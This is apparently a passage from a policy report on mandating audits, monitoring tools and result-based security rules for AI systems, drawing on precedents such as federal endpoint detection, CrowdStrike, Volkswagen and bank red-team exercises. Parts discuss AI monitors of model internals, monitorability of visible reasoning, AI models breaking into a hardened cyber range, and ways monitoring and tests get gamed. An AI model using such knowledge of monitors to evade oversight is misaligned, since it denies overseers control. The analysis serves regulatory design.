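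A related problem is that the word "audit" can describe almost any amount of scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. An Illinois audit would probably fall near the bottom, since the auditor reports once a year and works mostly from what the company provides. An IVO with access to unredacted records at any time could reach a higher level. If reports had to state their level, a buyer could at least tell when a cheap audit provided less assurance than an expensive one.

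### Access that developers control

Most outside testing of frontier models depends on the developer's permission. Only the developer can provide a version of the model without some of its safeguards, or time with the staff who trained it. The developer can offer this access to testers it trusts and withdraw it from those it doesn't.

Illinois gives auditors, but not testers, a legal right to the materials they reasonably need. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These precautions make sense for secrets worth billions of dollars, but they make an audit hard to re-check because the auditor may have no evidence to show a second expert.

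The right covers materials and doesn't mention interviews, although much of what an auditor needs to know isn't written down. The act's whistleblower protection covers safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor as a recipient. An employee who told the auditor that a test was a sham would be protected only if some other law applied.

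A dispute at OpenAI shows why this could matter. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the dismissals were communicated had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

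Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. A company needs rules about confidential information, and those rules still apply when an evaluator visits. But other employees now know that a colleague lost a job in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator. Some will probably say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A mandate could reduce this problem by stating what staff may tell an evaluator and protecting them when they share it.

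Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for independent evaluators to work inside the labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Evaluators there would hear about problems that staff never write down. They would also become harder to replace, because a rival evaluator would need months to learn how the lab works. But seeing the engineers every day may make them reluctant to embarrass them.

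### General firms or a few specialists?

The market for frontier audits will be small. Suppose ten developers qualify and each pays $2 million a year for its audit. A specialist firm with a permanent team that costs $5 million a year needs three clients to break even, so the market can support only three such firms. An accounting firm can break even with one client, because it can move most of the team to other work for the rest of the year.

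Whoever gets the first contracts will have an advantage in the next round. If a first audit takes 10,000 hours and a repeat takes 7,000, then at $200 an hour the existing auditor saves $600,000 and can underbid any newcomer. Part of this advantage is a real gain in efficiency, but a better newcomer may never get the chance to prove itself. Limiting how many consecutive years an auditor can serve would open the contract to rivals, but it would also mean more first-year audits by people who don't yet know the company.

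A regulator might also hesitate to punish an auditor when there are so few. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, but Andersen's collapse also left large companies with fewer auditors to choose from. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, and one had a conflict of interest with a particular developer, closing another would leave that developer with only one option.

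The Illinois act seems more likely to favour general audit firms. Its audit is mostly a check on records and controls, and the act borrows the language of accounting and lets a firm contract for technical knowledge. California's exemption would give accountants a further advantage if the state ever made audits compulsory. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have to judge whether precautions are adequate, so they would more likely come from the few specialists who already know the models and have worked with the developers. These specialists gained their advantage because developers chose to give them access, and a licence would add legal protection to it.

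However, California's ban on auditing one's own work could disqualify a specialist group that designed a developer's tests from auditing those tests. The specialists who know a company best may also be the ones most involved in its safety work.

An accounting firm might check an Illinois framework competently, but the public would be no safer if the framework promised nothing useful. A specialist firm might see that the promises were inadequate, but the Illinois act does not require auditors to give an opinion on that. Minimum requirements for frameworks would probably improve safety more than a rule about which profession does the audit.

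Firms considering this market also don't know how long the Illinois audit requirement will last. Once officials designate federal rules with equivalent audits, the state's act allows developers to comply by following those rules instead. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties of this kind. A specialist that hires a team in 2027 could find a year later that its clients need a federally licensed assessor. An accounting firm could give its team other work, but the specialist might go out of business, much as the Pentagon's pause threatened the small firms that had prepared to certify its contractors.

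## What would a mandate do to the market for AI monitoring tools?

A monitoring tool can monitor the bank's AI assistant all day, while an auditor may visit only once a year. Requiring monitoring could therefore do more good than requiring audits, if companies used the tools properly. But a company could buy a tool and ignore it, and an inspector would struggle to notice.

### From log to alarm

A monitoring tool usually does four jobs. It logs what the assistant received, what it replied and what it did in other systems, such as issuing a refund. It scores how suspicious this activity is, using either fixed rules (such as no more than five refunds to one account in a day) or a second AI model. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It then passes the case to an employee, or blocks the assistant until somebody can look. A firewall mostly checks one exchange at a time, but a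 monitoring tool can detect a pattern across many, such as forty refunds to one account.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about their limits.

"Monitoring" can also mean things that have little to do with security. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI monitoring into six kinds, based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. One kind covers attacks and misuse, while the others cover whether the system still does its job, whether its servers keep running, how well it serves its users, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. A bank whose tool only tracks server failures could truthfully tell an inspector that it monitors its AI.

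Rao and colleagues found that the market for monitoring tools was expanding quickly while best practices and validated methods were still "nascent". Here too, a mandate with an early deadline could take effect before there is a good test for the tools.

### A log that nobody reads

The American retailer Target passed a payment-card audit in September 2013. Later that year, its new monitoring tool raised alarms before thieves had sent 40 million customers' card numbers out of its network. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that Target's monitoring staff in India told headquarters about the alarms, but nobody there acted.

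Reviewing alarms can cost more than the software that raises them. If the bank's tool raises 1,000 alarms a day and each takes six minutes to review, the bank needs 100 hours of work a day, or twelve to thirteen full-time employees. It could save most of that labor cost by leaving the alarms unread, which would be symbolic adoption of the kind researchers suspected in hospitals.

These invented figures compare two banks that bought the same tool:

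| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds logged | 100% | 100% |
| Logs kept for | 12 months | 12 months |
| Alarms per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alarms reviewed within a day | 2% | 90% |
| Staged frauds stopped within a day, out of 20 | 1 | 16 |

An auditor could check the first three rows in an afternoon and would find no difference between the banks. Only the last two rows show that Bank A's customers have almost no protection.

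A tester might stage a fraud by getting the assistant to send a string of refunds to a test account. The test measures the time from the first refund until somebody blocks the account or switches off the function. Staff must not know the date, or the bank will put its best people on duty that week.

The share of alarms reviewed is cheaper to collect but easier to fake. The bank could raise the alarm threshold until the tool produced only 20 alarms a day, then review them all. Or it could pay someone to click "resolved" every three seconds, though an auditor might spot this by checking how long the reviews took. Neither trick would help the bank much in a test with a staged fraud, because someone would still have to stop the fraud.

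Twenty staged frauds are enough to show that nobody is reading a monitoring tool's log, but too few to rank good products. If a bank stops 16 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Testers would need about 900 staged frauds per tool to reliably distinguish one that catches 80% of frauds from one that catches 85%.

### What happened when agencies had to watch their computers

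Endpoint detection is the closest precedent for AI monitoring. It is software that runs on each laptop and server, records what programs do, and raises an alarm or isolates the machine if the activity looks like an intrusion. In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 required civilian federal agencies to install this software. In a separate memorandum, the White House budget office told them to improve their logs.

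GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) covers 23 large agencies. By August 2023 all of them had begun to install endpoint detection, and 16 reported that it covered at least 80% of their machines. That is fast for the federal government, and the mandate is probably a large part of the reason. But coverage doesn't show how many intrusions the software caught, or whether anyone responded.

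The budget office told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to develop a way of checking that the tools would detect and respond to common threats. According to GAO, CISA responded by tracking the software's "health and visibility coverage", which roughly means whether it is running and how many machines it can monitor. These facts are useful and much easier to collect than detection rates.

Two later accounts of the programme conflict, and neither gives a detection rate. In MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*, the programme's manager says that CISA has finished helping agencies deploy the tools. But GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) found that CISA had not finalised key activities supporting endpoint detection, and that the wider programme had data quality problems.

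Agencies did worse on logging. Twenty of the 23 missed the August 2023 deadline for the required level, and 17 were still at the lowest level, "not effective". Agencies were short of money and staff, and one expected to need a team three times as large. The National Science Foundation, one of the three that met the deadline, attributed its success partly to "enhanced licensing" with its existing log-software provider. This is a small example of a mandate increasing an incumbent vendor's revenue.

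The scores were also a poor guide to which agencies could detect an intrusion. In June 2023 the State Department discovered that hackers linked to China had been reading its email. According to the federal Cyber Safety Review Board, State was the first victim to notice, because its staff had written their own rule to analyse a log of who opened which messages. Two months later, State was among the 17 agencies at the lowest level. The scoring was all-or-nothing, so an agency that had met 98% of the first level's requirements still counted as "not effective". State would have scored well on this incident if the measure had been time to detection, though one success doesn't prove that its monitoring was good overall.

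### Did compliance make CrowdStrike big?

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, one of the largest suppliers of endpoint detection, sent its customers an update with a detection rule that used 21 pieces of data, but the software on their machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing piece, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

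The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that run essential services, and the update went to all of them at once. Under a mandate that only measured coverage, every crashed computer would have counted as protected. AI monitoring could fail in a similar way if hundreds of banks let one vendor's tool switch off their AI assistants and the vendor sent out a faulty update. CrowdStrike now releases this type of update in stages, and a mandate could require AI monitoring vendors to do the same.

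Federal compliance helped CrowdStrike sell its product. CrowdStrike (2021) announced that CISA had chosen it as one of the major platforms for the executive order's endpoint programme. CMS, which runs Medicare, describes the software as "CISA-approved" and in line with federal requirements in *What You Need to Know About the CrowdStrike and Tenable One* (2026). A start-up without that label would have found it harder to get a meeting.

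But CrowdStrike was growing quickly before the order. It reported 9,896 subscription customers in January 2021, 82% more than a year earlier. The number grew by 65% over the next year, during which the order was issued. That is fast, but slower than the year before, so it doesn't look like a surge caused by a federal rule. Most of the customers were also private companies that the order didn't bind. Some of them probably had their own compliance reasons, because insurers and auditors had also started to ask for endpoint detection.

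There is some evidence that the product was good. In 2024 the American non-profit MITRE staged an intrusion against several security services without telling them which techniques to expect, and CrowdStrike reported an average detection time of four minutes. Companies publicise the tests they do well in, but detection speed does matter to customers.

The federal market also remained open to other large suppliers. For example, DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, built its endpoint service on Microsoft Defender. Compliance therefore probably explains part of CrowdStrike's federal business and a smaller part of its overall reach. It may have helped the big platforms as a group against newcomers, but nobody seems to have measured that.

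Few CrowdStrike customers left after the outage, and the company reported a 97% retention rate for the quarter that ended in October 2024. Customers may have stayed because the product was good, because CrowdStrike offered them generous terms, or because replacing software on every computer is slow and expensive. This difficulty can protect an incumbent with or without a mandate, but a mandate makes it harder for a customer to go without the software while switching.

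### Logging duties now

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The supplier and the company that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The user must also monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 72 adds post-market monitoring, which requires the supplier to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after the sale.

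Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules would cover the bank's loan-scoring system, but probably not an assistant that only answers questions and issues refunds.

The EU rules are better than a plain storage requirement because they also require people to oversee the system and analyse the data. But they set no time limit for detecting a problem and no minimum share of alarms to review. A company could appoint an overseer who has one hour a day to read 1,000 alarms.

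In the United States, the newest logging rule binds federal agencies. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), also known as M-26-14, replaced the 2021 logging memorandum on 22 May. It covers agencies' information systems in general, so it should reach many of the AI systems they run, but it has no special requirements for logging what an AI model does. Agencies must get every part of their logging to level 3 of a new scale within 320 days after CISA publishes technical guidance, which was due by 20 August 2026. Level 3 requires the following:

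| Part of the scale | What level 3 requires |
|---|---|
| Inventory | At least 90% of equipment on a central list, updated daily |
| Coverage | Required logs available for at least 90% of listed equipment |
| Alerts | Usable alerts for at least 70% of the baseline requirements, with routine tuning |
| Retention | Logs searchable for 3 months and retrievable for 12 |
| Protection | Logs encrypted and regularly checked for tampering |

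An agency could meet nearly all of these requirements without reading its alarms. The exception is routine tuning, because someone has to look at what the detection rules produce to improve them. The scale doesn't measure the share of alarms reviewed or the time to detect an intrusion, although the memorandum's stated aim is for agencies to flag unusual activity promptly and respond in time. The retention figures are also inconsistent, since an appendix sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs, twice what level 3 requires.

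Vendors responded quickly to the memorandum. Akamai matched one of its existing products to the real-time monitoring goal and another to the goal of investigating intrusions before CISA had published guidance on how to meet them. Splunk, which sells log software, produced its own guide to complying through Splunk. A sales document that maps products to a rule contains no evidence about intrusions caught, though the products may well suit the job. Established vendors can also more easily spare the staff to write such a document for every new rule.

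### When the required method gets old

The 2021 logging memorandum shows what can happen when a rule prescribes a method. It required agencies to keep huge amounts of data for set periods, so vendors that charged by data volume stood to benefit. An official at one agency told GAO that the agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have to collect 70 to comply. After the memorandum had been in force for almost five years, OMB concluded that keeping so much data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

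A single budget director could rescind that memorandum, but amending a statute would require a legislature. Any vendor that had built its business on the old method would have a reason to lobby against the amendment.

AI monitoring methods may become outdated faster than logging did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, reported findings that make a model's visible reasoning less dependable to monitor, as did OpenAI researchers in November 2026. A law that required companies to review that reasoning could keep them paying for those reviews long after better evidence became available. An inspector would have to fail a company that switched to a better method before the law changed.

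Vaguer wording, such as the EU's duty to record events, should still make sense in ten years, but it is easy to satisfy with a log that nobody reads. M-26-14 tries to avoid both problems by putting the goals in the memorandum and the technical detail in CISA's guidance, which CISA must review at least once a year. After each update, agencies have 120 days to get back to level 3. Annual updates should keep the methods current, but a small vendor might have to change its product every year to stay eligible. The percentages remain in the memorandum, outside the guidance that CISA updates.

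A rule based on staged incidents would go out of date more slowly, because testers could change the incidents without changing the rule. If criminals switched from stealing through refunds to using the assistant to change customers' addresses, the next test could include an address change. The bank could detect it with whatever method worked best that year.

### Would developers end up selling the monitors?

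An outside monitoring vendor, such as a firewall vendor, usually can't read a rented model's internal calculations. Developers already use those calculations to monitor their own systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that runs from probes of a model's internal activity to a human response. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors, often built from developers' own models, are now the main oversight of the agents those companies use internally.

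If a mandate required companies to monitor a model's internal activity, usually only the model's developer could supply the tools. The exceptions are models whose weights anyone can download, because independent vendors can run and inspect those themselves.

The hack of the State Department's email shows the risk of letting one supplier control the evidence. Microsoft ran the email service, and only customers with a premium licence got the log that exposed the hackers. After the intrusion became public, Microsoft agreed to provide more logs at no extra charge. An AI developer could likewise charge extra for its alarms, or make them work only with its own software.

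A developer that monitors its own model also has mixed motives, because it wants to catch fraud but each alarm is evidence that its product misbehaved. Outside checks could help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess the company's models and safeguards, including its monitoring systems. Few monitoring products get that much outside scrutiny, but OpenAI runs the pilot and could end it.

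Much of the evidence useful to the bank lies outside the model. The forty refunds appear in its own payment records, whichever model approved them, and many vendors already sell software that checks such records for fraud. If the bank used models from three developers and relied on each developer's monitor, it might miss a thief who took a few refunds through each. It would also have to replace its monitoring whenever it changed models, so it would be more reluctant to leave a developer that raised its prices.

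The wording of a mandate could determine who supplies the market. A requirement to "monitor the model's internal activity" would give most of the market to AI developers, while a requirement to "detect and stop unauthorised refunds within an hour" would leave it open to payment-fraud companies, AI monitoring start-ups and a bank's own engineers. Regulators could still use what developers see by requiring them to send their alarms, in a common format, to whichever tool the customer has chosen. An independent vendor could then combine those alarms with the bank's payment records, which the developer normally can't see.

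## Could a mandate require results instead of products?

A duty to stop unauthorised refunds within an hour would leave a bank free to buy any product, or none. Buying a product just to tick a box would waste money, because owning it would not help the bank comply. A start-up could win the contract without being on an approved list, so long as its product worked. Result-based rules could therefore avoid both rewarding ineffective products and protecting incumbents, but only if a regulator can measure the result. Companies often find it cheaper to make the measured result look better than to improve security.

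### Setting a target and leaving the method open

Pollution limits are the usual example of a mandate that requires results. A regulator caps what a car or factory may emit and lets the company find the cheapest way to comply. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese complains that the supposed superiority of such rules "remains largely theoretical", and describes several that went wrong.

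Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, using software that cleaned the exhaust properly only when it detected a laboratory test. Other companies complied without cheating but still made products that put people at risk. American regulators required medicine containers that children couldn't open, and manufacturers made containers that many adults couldn't open either. Some of those adults left the containers open, which increased the risk to children. Early air bags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, and bags that passed put children and smaller adults in extra danger.

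A bank with a target for refund fraud could make the same mistake by refusing almost every refund. Regulators eventually required medicine containers to be hard for children to open but manageable for adults. A fraud target would likewise need to be paired with a measure of how many honest customers the bank turns away.

Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that performance-based rules work only when regulators can be sure how companies really perform. Regulators could probably be sure about refund fraud, because it happens often, the bank's payment records show the refunds, and a regulator could compare the bank's figures with customers' complaints.

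Results are much harder to judge when the harm is rare. The invented firm had a 9% chance of an incident each year with a checkbox product and a 4% chance with an effective one. Its chance of a clean record after five years is 62% with the checkbox product and 82% with the effective one, so a clean record is very weak evidence of good protection. A regulator could pool records, but would need about 380 similar firms using each product to reliably see the difference within a year.

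Pooling can't help with catastrophes at the largest AI developers, because there are too few developers. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be a 90% chance that none happened. Halving each developer's risk would only raise that to 95%. For harms like these, a result-based rule has to use test results, and companies can game tests.

### Requiring effort instead

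A mandate could avoid measuring results by requiring a fixed amount of effort. *COMMAND* (Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan, 2022) proposes an "open mandate" under which a product's maker must devote a set share of resources to security, such as 10% of its development budget or of a computer's processing power, but decides how to use it. Nobody seems to have tried this as a law, so the evidence comes from a simulation and some laboratory work.

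The simulation pitted attackers against defenders under many combinations of assumptions. With no mandate, defenders suffered no thefts in about 65% of the combinations. Compulsory spending of 10% raised that to 73%, and 20% raised it to about 80%. The first increase is an 8-point rise in the share of combinations without theft, though Hastings and colleagues describe it as an 8% reduction in losses.

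The obvious objection is that a company can spend money on security without becoming more secure, and the simulation doesn't resolve it. In the simulation, each dollar of security spending raises the cost of an attack by some fraction of a dollar, with fractions tested across the whole range. A company that only wanted to comply could spend on measures that raise the cost of an attack by almost nothing. Hastings and colleagues assume that vendors act in good faith and leave cheating to future work.

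Their method of enforcement could even reward waste, because it measures security by how much the security features slow a device down. Software on each device estimates the slowdown. The average error was under one percentage point for both defences they tested, although single estimates for one of them were often much further off. But good engineers try to reduce the slowdown. When Anthropic found a way to run its filters with less computing power, the saving would have counted as a cut in security under such a rule.

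Users may not accept the slowdown either. In an experiment with 83 people, Hastings and colleagues estimated that a typical user would want $2.27 a day to put up with a computer that ran 10% slower. That comes to more than $800 a year, enough to buy a new computer.

An open mandate has one advantage for small vendors, because 10% of a small budget is a small sum, whereas a certification fee is the same for everybody. It might also suit protections that need continued funding to work. The bank that left 98% of its alarms unread had bought the right tool but saved money on staff, and a minimum budget for reviewing alarms would at least have removed that saving.

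### Tests that companies can't prepare for

A public institute could attack a company's systems without warning, change the attacks each time and report the results to the regulator. Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions tests because its software could recognize the test conditions. In Gujarat, engineers made unannounced visits to re-check factory chimneys, as part of a system that made auditors far more honest.

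Government hackers already test computer networks in a similar way. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which the American cybersecurity agency gained control of the central account systems at two operators of critical infrastructure. Staff at one operator detected and contained the initial intrusion, while staff at the other noticed nothing. A list of the operators' security products would probably not have revealed that difference, though two tests are far too few to compare products.

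AI could make such tests much cheaper to repeat. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network at AISI, the British government's testing institute, without human help. The institute had not planted a route for them to find. An institute with models like these could test forty competing products in the time a human team needs for one or two.

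The main weakness is that an attack is no longer secret once a vendor's product has received it. Suppose an institute keeps a collection of 10,000 attacks and draws 200 at random for each bank it tests. A vendor that protects one of those banks sees 2% of the collection, while one that protects fifty sees about 64% and can train its product on those attacks. A test that reused old attacks would therefore favour established vendors, even if the institute treated every vendor alike.

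Writing new attacks for every round would prevent this, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable, so the institute would have to test competing products in the same round. It could publish the attacks afterwards, which would also help with lawsuits, because a company facing a fine for failing a test will want to see it. Coglianese points out that flexible standards have not protected the American environmental regulator from lawsuits.

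### Attack exercises at banks

Financial regulators have the most experience of testing whole organisations. Britain's started their programme, CBEST, in 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators usually choose the firm, which hires two accredited providers. One studies who might attack the firm and how, and the other uses those attackers' methods on the firm's live systems. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the defenders react as they would to a real attack. Afterwards the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses the testers found, and the regulator supervises the work.

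The European Central Bank's version, TIBER-EU, works much the same way, and the ECB lists 20 countries that have adopted it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes these exercises compulsory for selected financial firms. The expected interval between exercises for critical firms is three years, according to FMA's *DORA*, guidance from the Austrian financial regulator.

The exercises do find problems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which attackers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per firm. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched computers, passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. Some firms had monitoring software so poorly tuned that it missed the early stages of the attack. Yet when the firms rated their own threat intelligence work, their scores beat the targets in every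 area.

It is less clear that the exercises make firms safer. Regulators were still finding basic gaps 11 years after CBEST began. The gaps might have been worse without it, but the published findings don't follow individual firms over time or compare them with untested ones. The Bank of England now advises firms to fix underlying causes and check that each repair reduced the risk.

This kind of testing would suit an AI mandate well because testers don't care which product the bank uses, so a refund limit could count for as much as a filter. But the findings stay largely confidential. A bank that learns its monitoring tool missed an attack has little reason to tell other banks, so the tool may keep its good reputation.

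The exercises also have no pass mark. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes them as a way to learn about strengths and weaknesses. This probably helps keep the tests rigorous, because a bank gains little by hiring a weak attacker. If a mandate fined banks for bad results, they would have the same reason to seek lenient testers as the factories in Gujarat did. The regulator would have to assign the testers itself or re-check their work.

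Entering the testing market is fairly hard. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) calls for a team of at least three, a manager with five years' experience and five references from earlier assignments. The requirements are strict because a clumsy attack could crash a bank's live systems. A new firm can get its references from ordinary security tests, so it isn't completely shut out. The ECB also strongly recommends hiring a different provider each time. Banks may use their own staff as attackers, but Blaze Infosec's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing for DORA* notes that every third exercise needs an outside team.

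### Published scores

A regulator could publish scores for AI safeguards, similar to the crash-test ratings that car buyers can look up. The main benefit would be showing every buyer which products had failed, since an exercise at a single bank does little to inform other buyers.

Crash tests have improved cars, although manufacturers do build for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, began crashing the driver's front corner of cars into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute then started to rate the passenger's side too. Its tests remain useful partly because it adds to them, and partly because manufacturers can't refuse to take part, since the institute can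 buy their cars from dealers.

Security vendors can refuse. Since 2019 the American non-profit MITRE has staged attacks against endpoint security products and published the results without ranking them. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Vendors taking part | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average 73% |
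| 2024 | 19 | Two thirds of vendors below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average almost 100% |

The average score was near perfect in 2025 partly because many weaker vendors had left after the hard 2024 test. MITRE also announces in advance which attackers it will imitate, and vendors can adjust their products during the test, so the high average doesn't show that security products suddenly became excellent.

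In 2024 MITRE had tried to make the test more realistic by adding harmless activity that a product should ignore. According to Techzine, some vendors responded with settings that raised an alarm about nearly everything, which no real security team could tolerate. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations* reports that, according to MITRE's William Booth, some products had higher rates of false alarms than of detections. The published figures at least showed this problem, whereas a simple pass mark for detection would have hidden it.

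Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round of MITRE's evaluations, saying they wanted to focus on their products. Fear of bad scores does not obviously explain the withdrawals, since Palo Alto Networks had reported detecting every technique in the previous two rounds. Charles Clancy, MITRE's technology chief, concedes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that the test may have become too hard and that a forum for consulting vendors had lapsed. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity rather than security.

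Palo Alto Networks has since joined a rival test, PIVOT, run by the British company SE Labs. Other participants include CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). PIVOT's hackers follow each attack to the end, to distinguish a product that stopped the attacker from one that only detected them. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before publication, which SE Labs expects in January 2027. PIVOT may well be a better test, but when vendors can choose between tests, a tester that wants to keep them has a reason not to embarrass them.

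A mandate could remove that choice by letting a public institute buy each product as an ordinary customer, install it with the default settings and publish the results. Many software licences forbid customers from publishing test results, so the law would have to override those terms. Small vendors could gain a lot from this. ManageEngine, which was developing its own endpoint product, told Infosecurity Magazine that independent tests help customers trust it. A good score from a public institute would help such a company more than exhibiting at another conference.

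### Learning from real failures

Incident reports can reveal weaknesses that tests miss, because real attackers don't follow a tester's plan. For each serious incident, a company would report which safeguards were running, with what settings, which ones detected the attack and what stopped it. If forty banks reported that hidden text in PDF files had got past the same filter, the filter's other customers would know what to check.

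American aviation has used voluntary reports this way since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for unintentional violations, so investigators hear about near misses as well as crashes. Companies would probably also be more open about failed safeguards if their reports didn't lead straight to a fine.

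The EU has taken a stricter approach with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products from cameras to robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first report within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. It is too early to judge the results. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, predicts that the duty will become less useful as automation puts almost every product under constant attack.

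Raw counts of incidents would be misleading. A popular product appears in more reports because more companies use it, and a good monitoring tool detects incidents that a bad one misses. Regulators would need to know how many customers each product has and how each incident was discovered.

Even with careful counting of incidents, established vendors could more easily prove that their products work. A vendor with 20 incidents a year among 1,000 customers can show that its true rate is probably between 1% and 3%. A start-up with no incidents among 20 customers can show only that its rate is probably below 17%. The start-up's product may be much better, but the company would need a test to prove it.

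### Certificates and rules that expire

A test result also goes out of date. Mayoral-Vilches argues this about the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027. The manufacturer has to fix flaws for years after the sale, but the formal check happens only before the product goes on the market and again if the manufacturer substantially changes it. A camera that was secure when checked may become easy to break into as attackers improve, even if nobody has changed it.

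Mayoral-Vilches supports this with data on how quickly attackers use newly disclosed flaws. Among exploited flaws, the median delay fell from 771 days in 2018 to about five in 2023 and zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits, and that much of the fall came before AI agents could do this work. The argument still holds, because faster attacks make a certificate out of date whether or not AI caused the speedup.

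The renewal date matters because attackers improve. If an AI firewall lets through 2% of attacks when certified, and attackers' success rate doubles every year, it will let through 4% after one year and 16% after three. A buyer near the end of a three-year certificate would be relying on a figure about one-eighth of the actual rate.

Mayoral-Vilches wants to replace the single check with continuous defence by AI agents. In trials, a defensive agent cut the share of attack goals achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. But Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells the agent, and does not report the number of trials. A law requiring products to carry a defensive agent would again mandate a product, and the companies that already sell such agents would gain most.

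Another of the paper's proposals avoids this problem. Regulators could order a new check when attackers' abilities jump, as well as when the product changes. For example, AISI's report that AI models had broken into its hardened network might justify one. Companies could pass the new check with any defence that worked.

The mandate itself can also be written to expire unless lawmakers renew it. The American logging memorandum that made agencies store huge amounts of data stayed in force for almost five years. An automatic review after two years might have ended it sooner.

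The record of expiry dates is not very encouraging. Many American states introduced them in the 1970s and 1980s for rules such as occupational licensing, which can protect established workers from competition. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons later found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had abolished a licence and kept it abolished, or at least tried to. People who benefit from a rule turn up at its review to defend it, while those it keeps out of the market often don't know about the review.

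Useful laws can also lapse by accident. A US law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. An expiry date would work better if the regulator had to publish evidence on the rule's effects well before that date, including how many new vendors had entered the market and how their products had scored.

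### Would frequent tests favour rich vendors?

Frequent tests keep scores current, but they can recreate the barrier that result-based rules should remove. Suppose three testers attack a product full time for twelve weeks at $200 an hour each, which costs $288,000. A large vendor could easily pay that every year, but a small vendor that earns $200,000 a year from 20 customers could not. Testing every three years would reduce the average cost to $96,000 a year, which the small vendor might barely survive, but its score could be badly out of date before the next test.

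Public funding would remove the fee. Evaluating forty products at $288,000 each would cost about $11.5 million a year, a small sum compared with the $2.1 billion that larger companies paid for six AI security start-ups. The work would also need few staff. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that 12 to 15 people worked on MITRE's evaluations.

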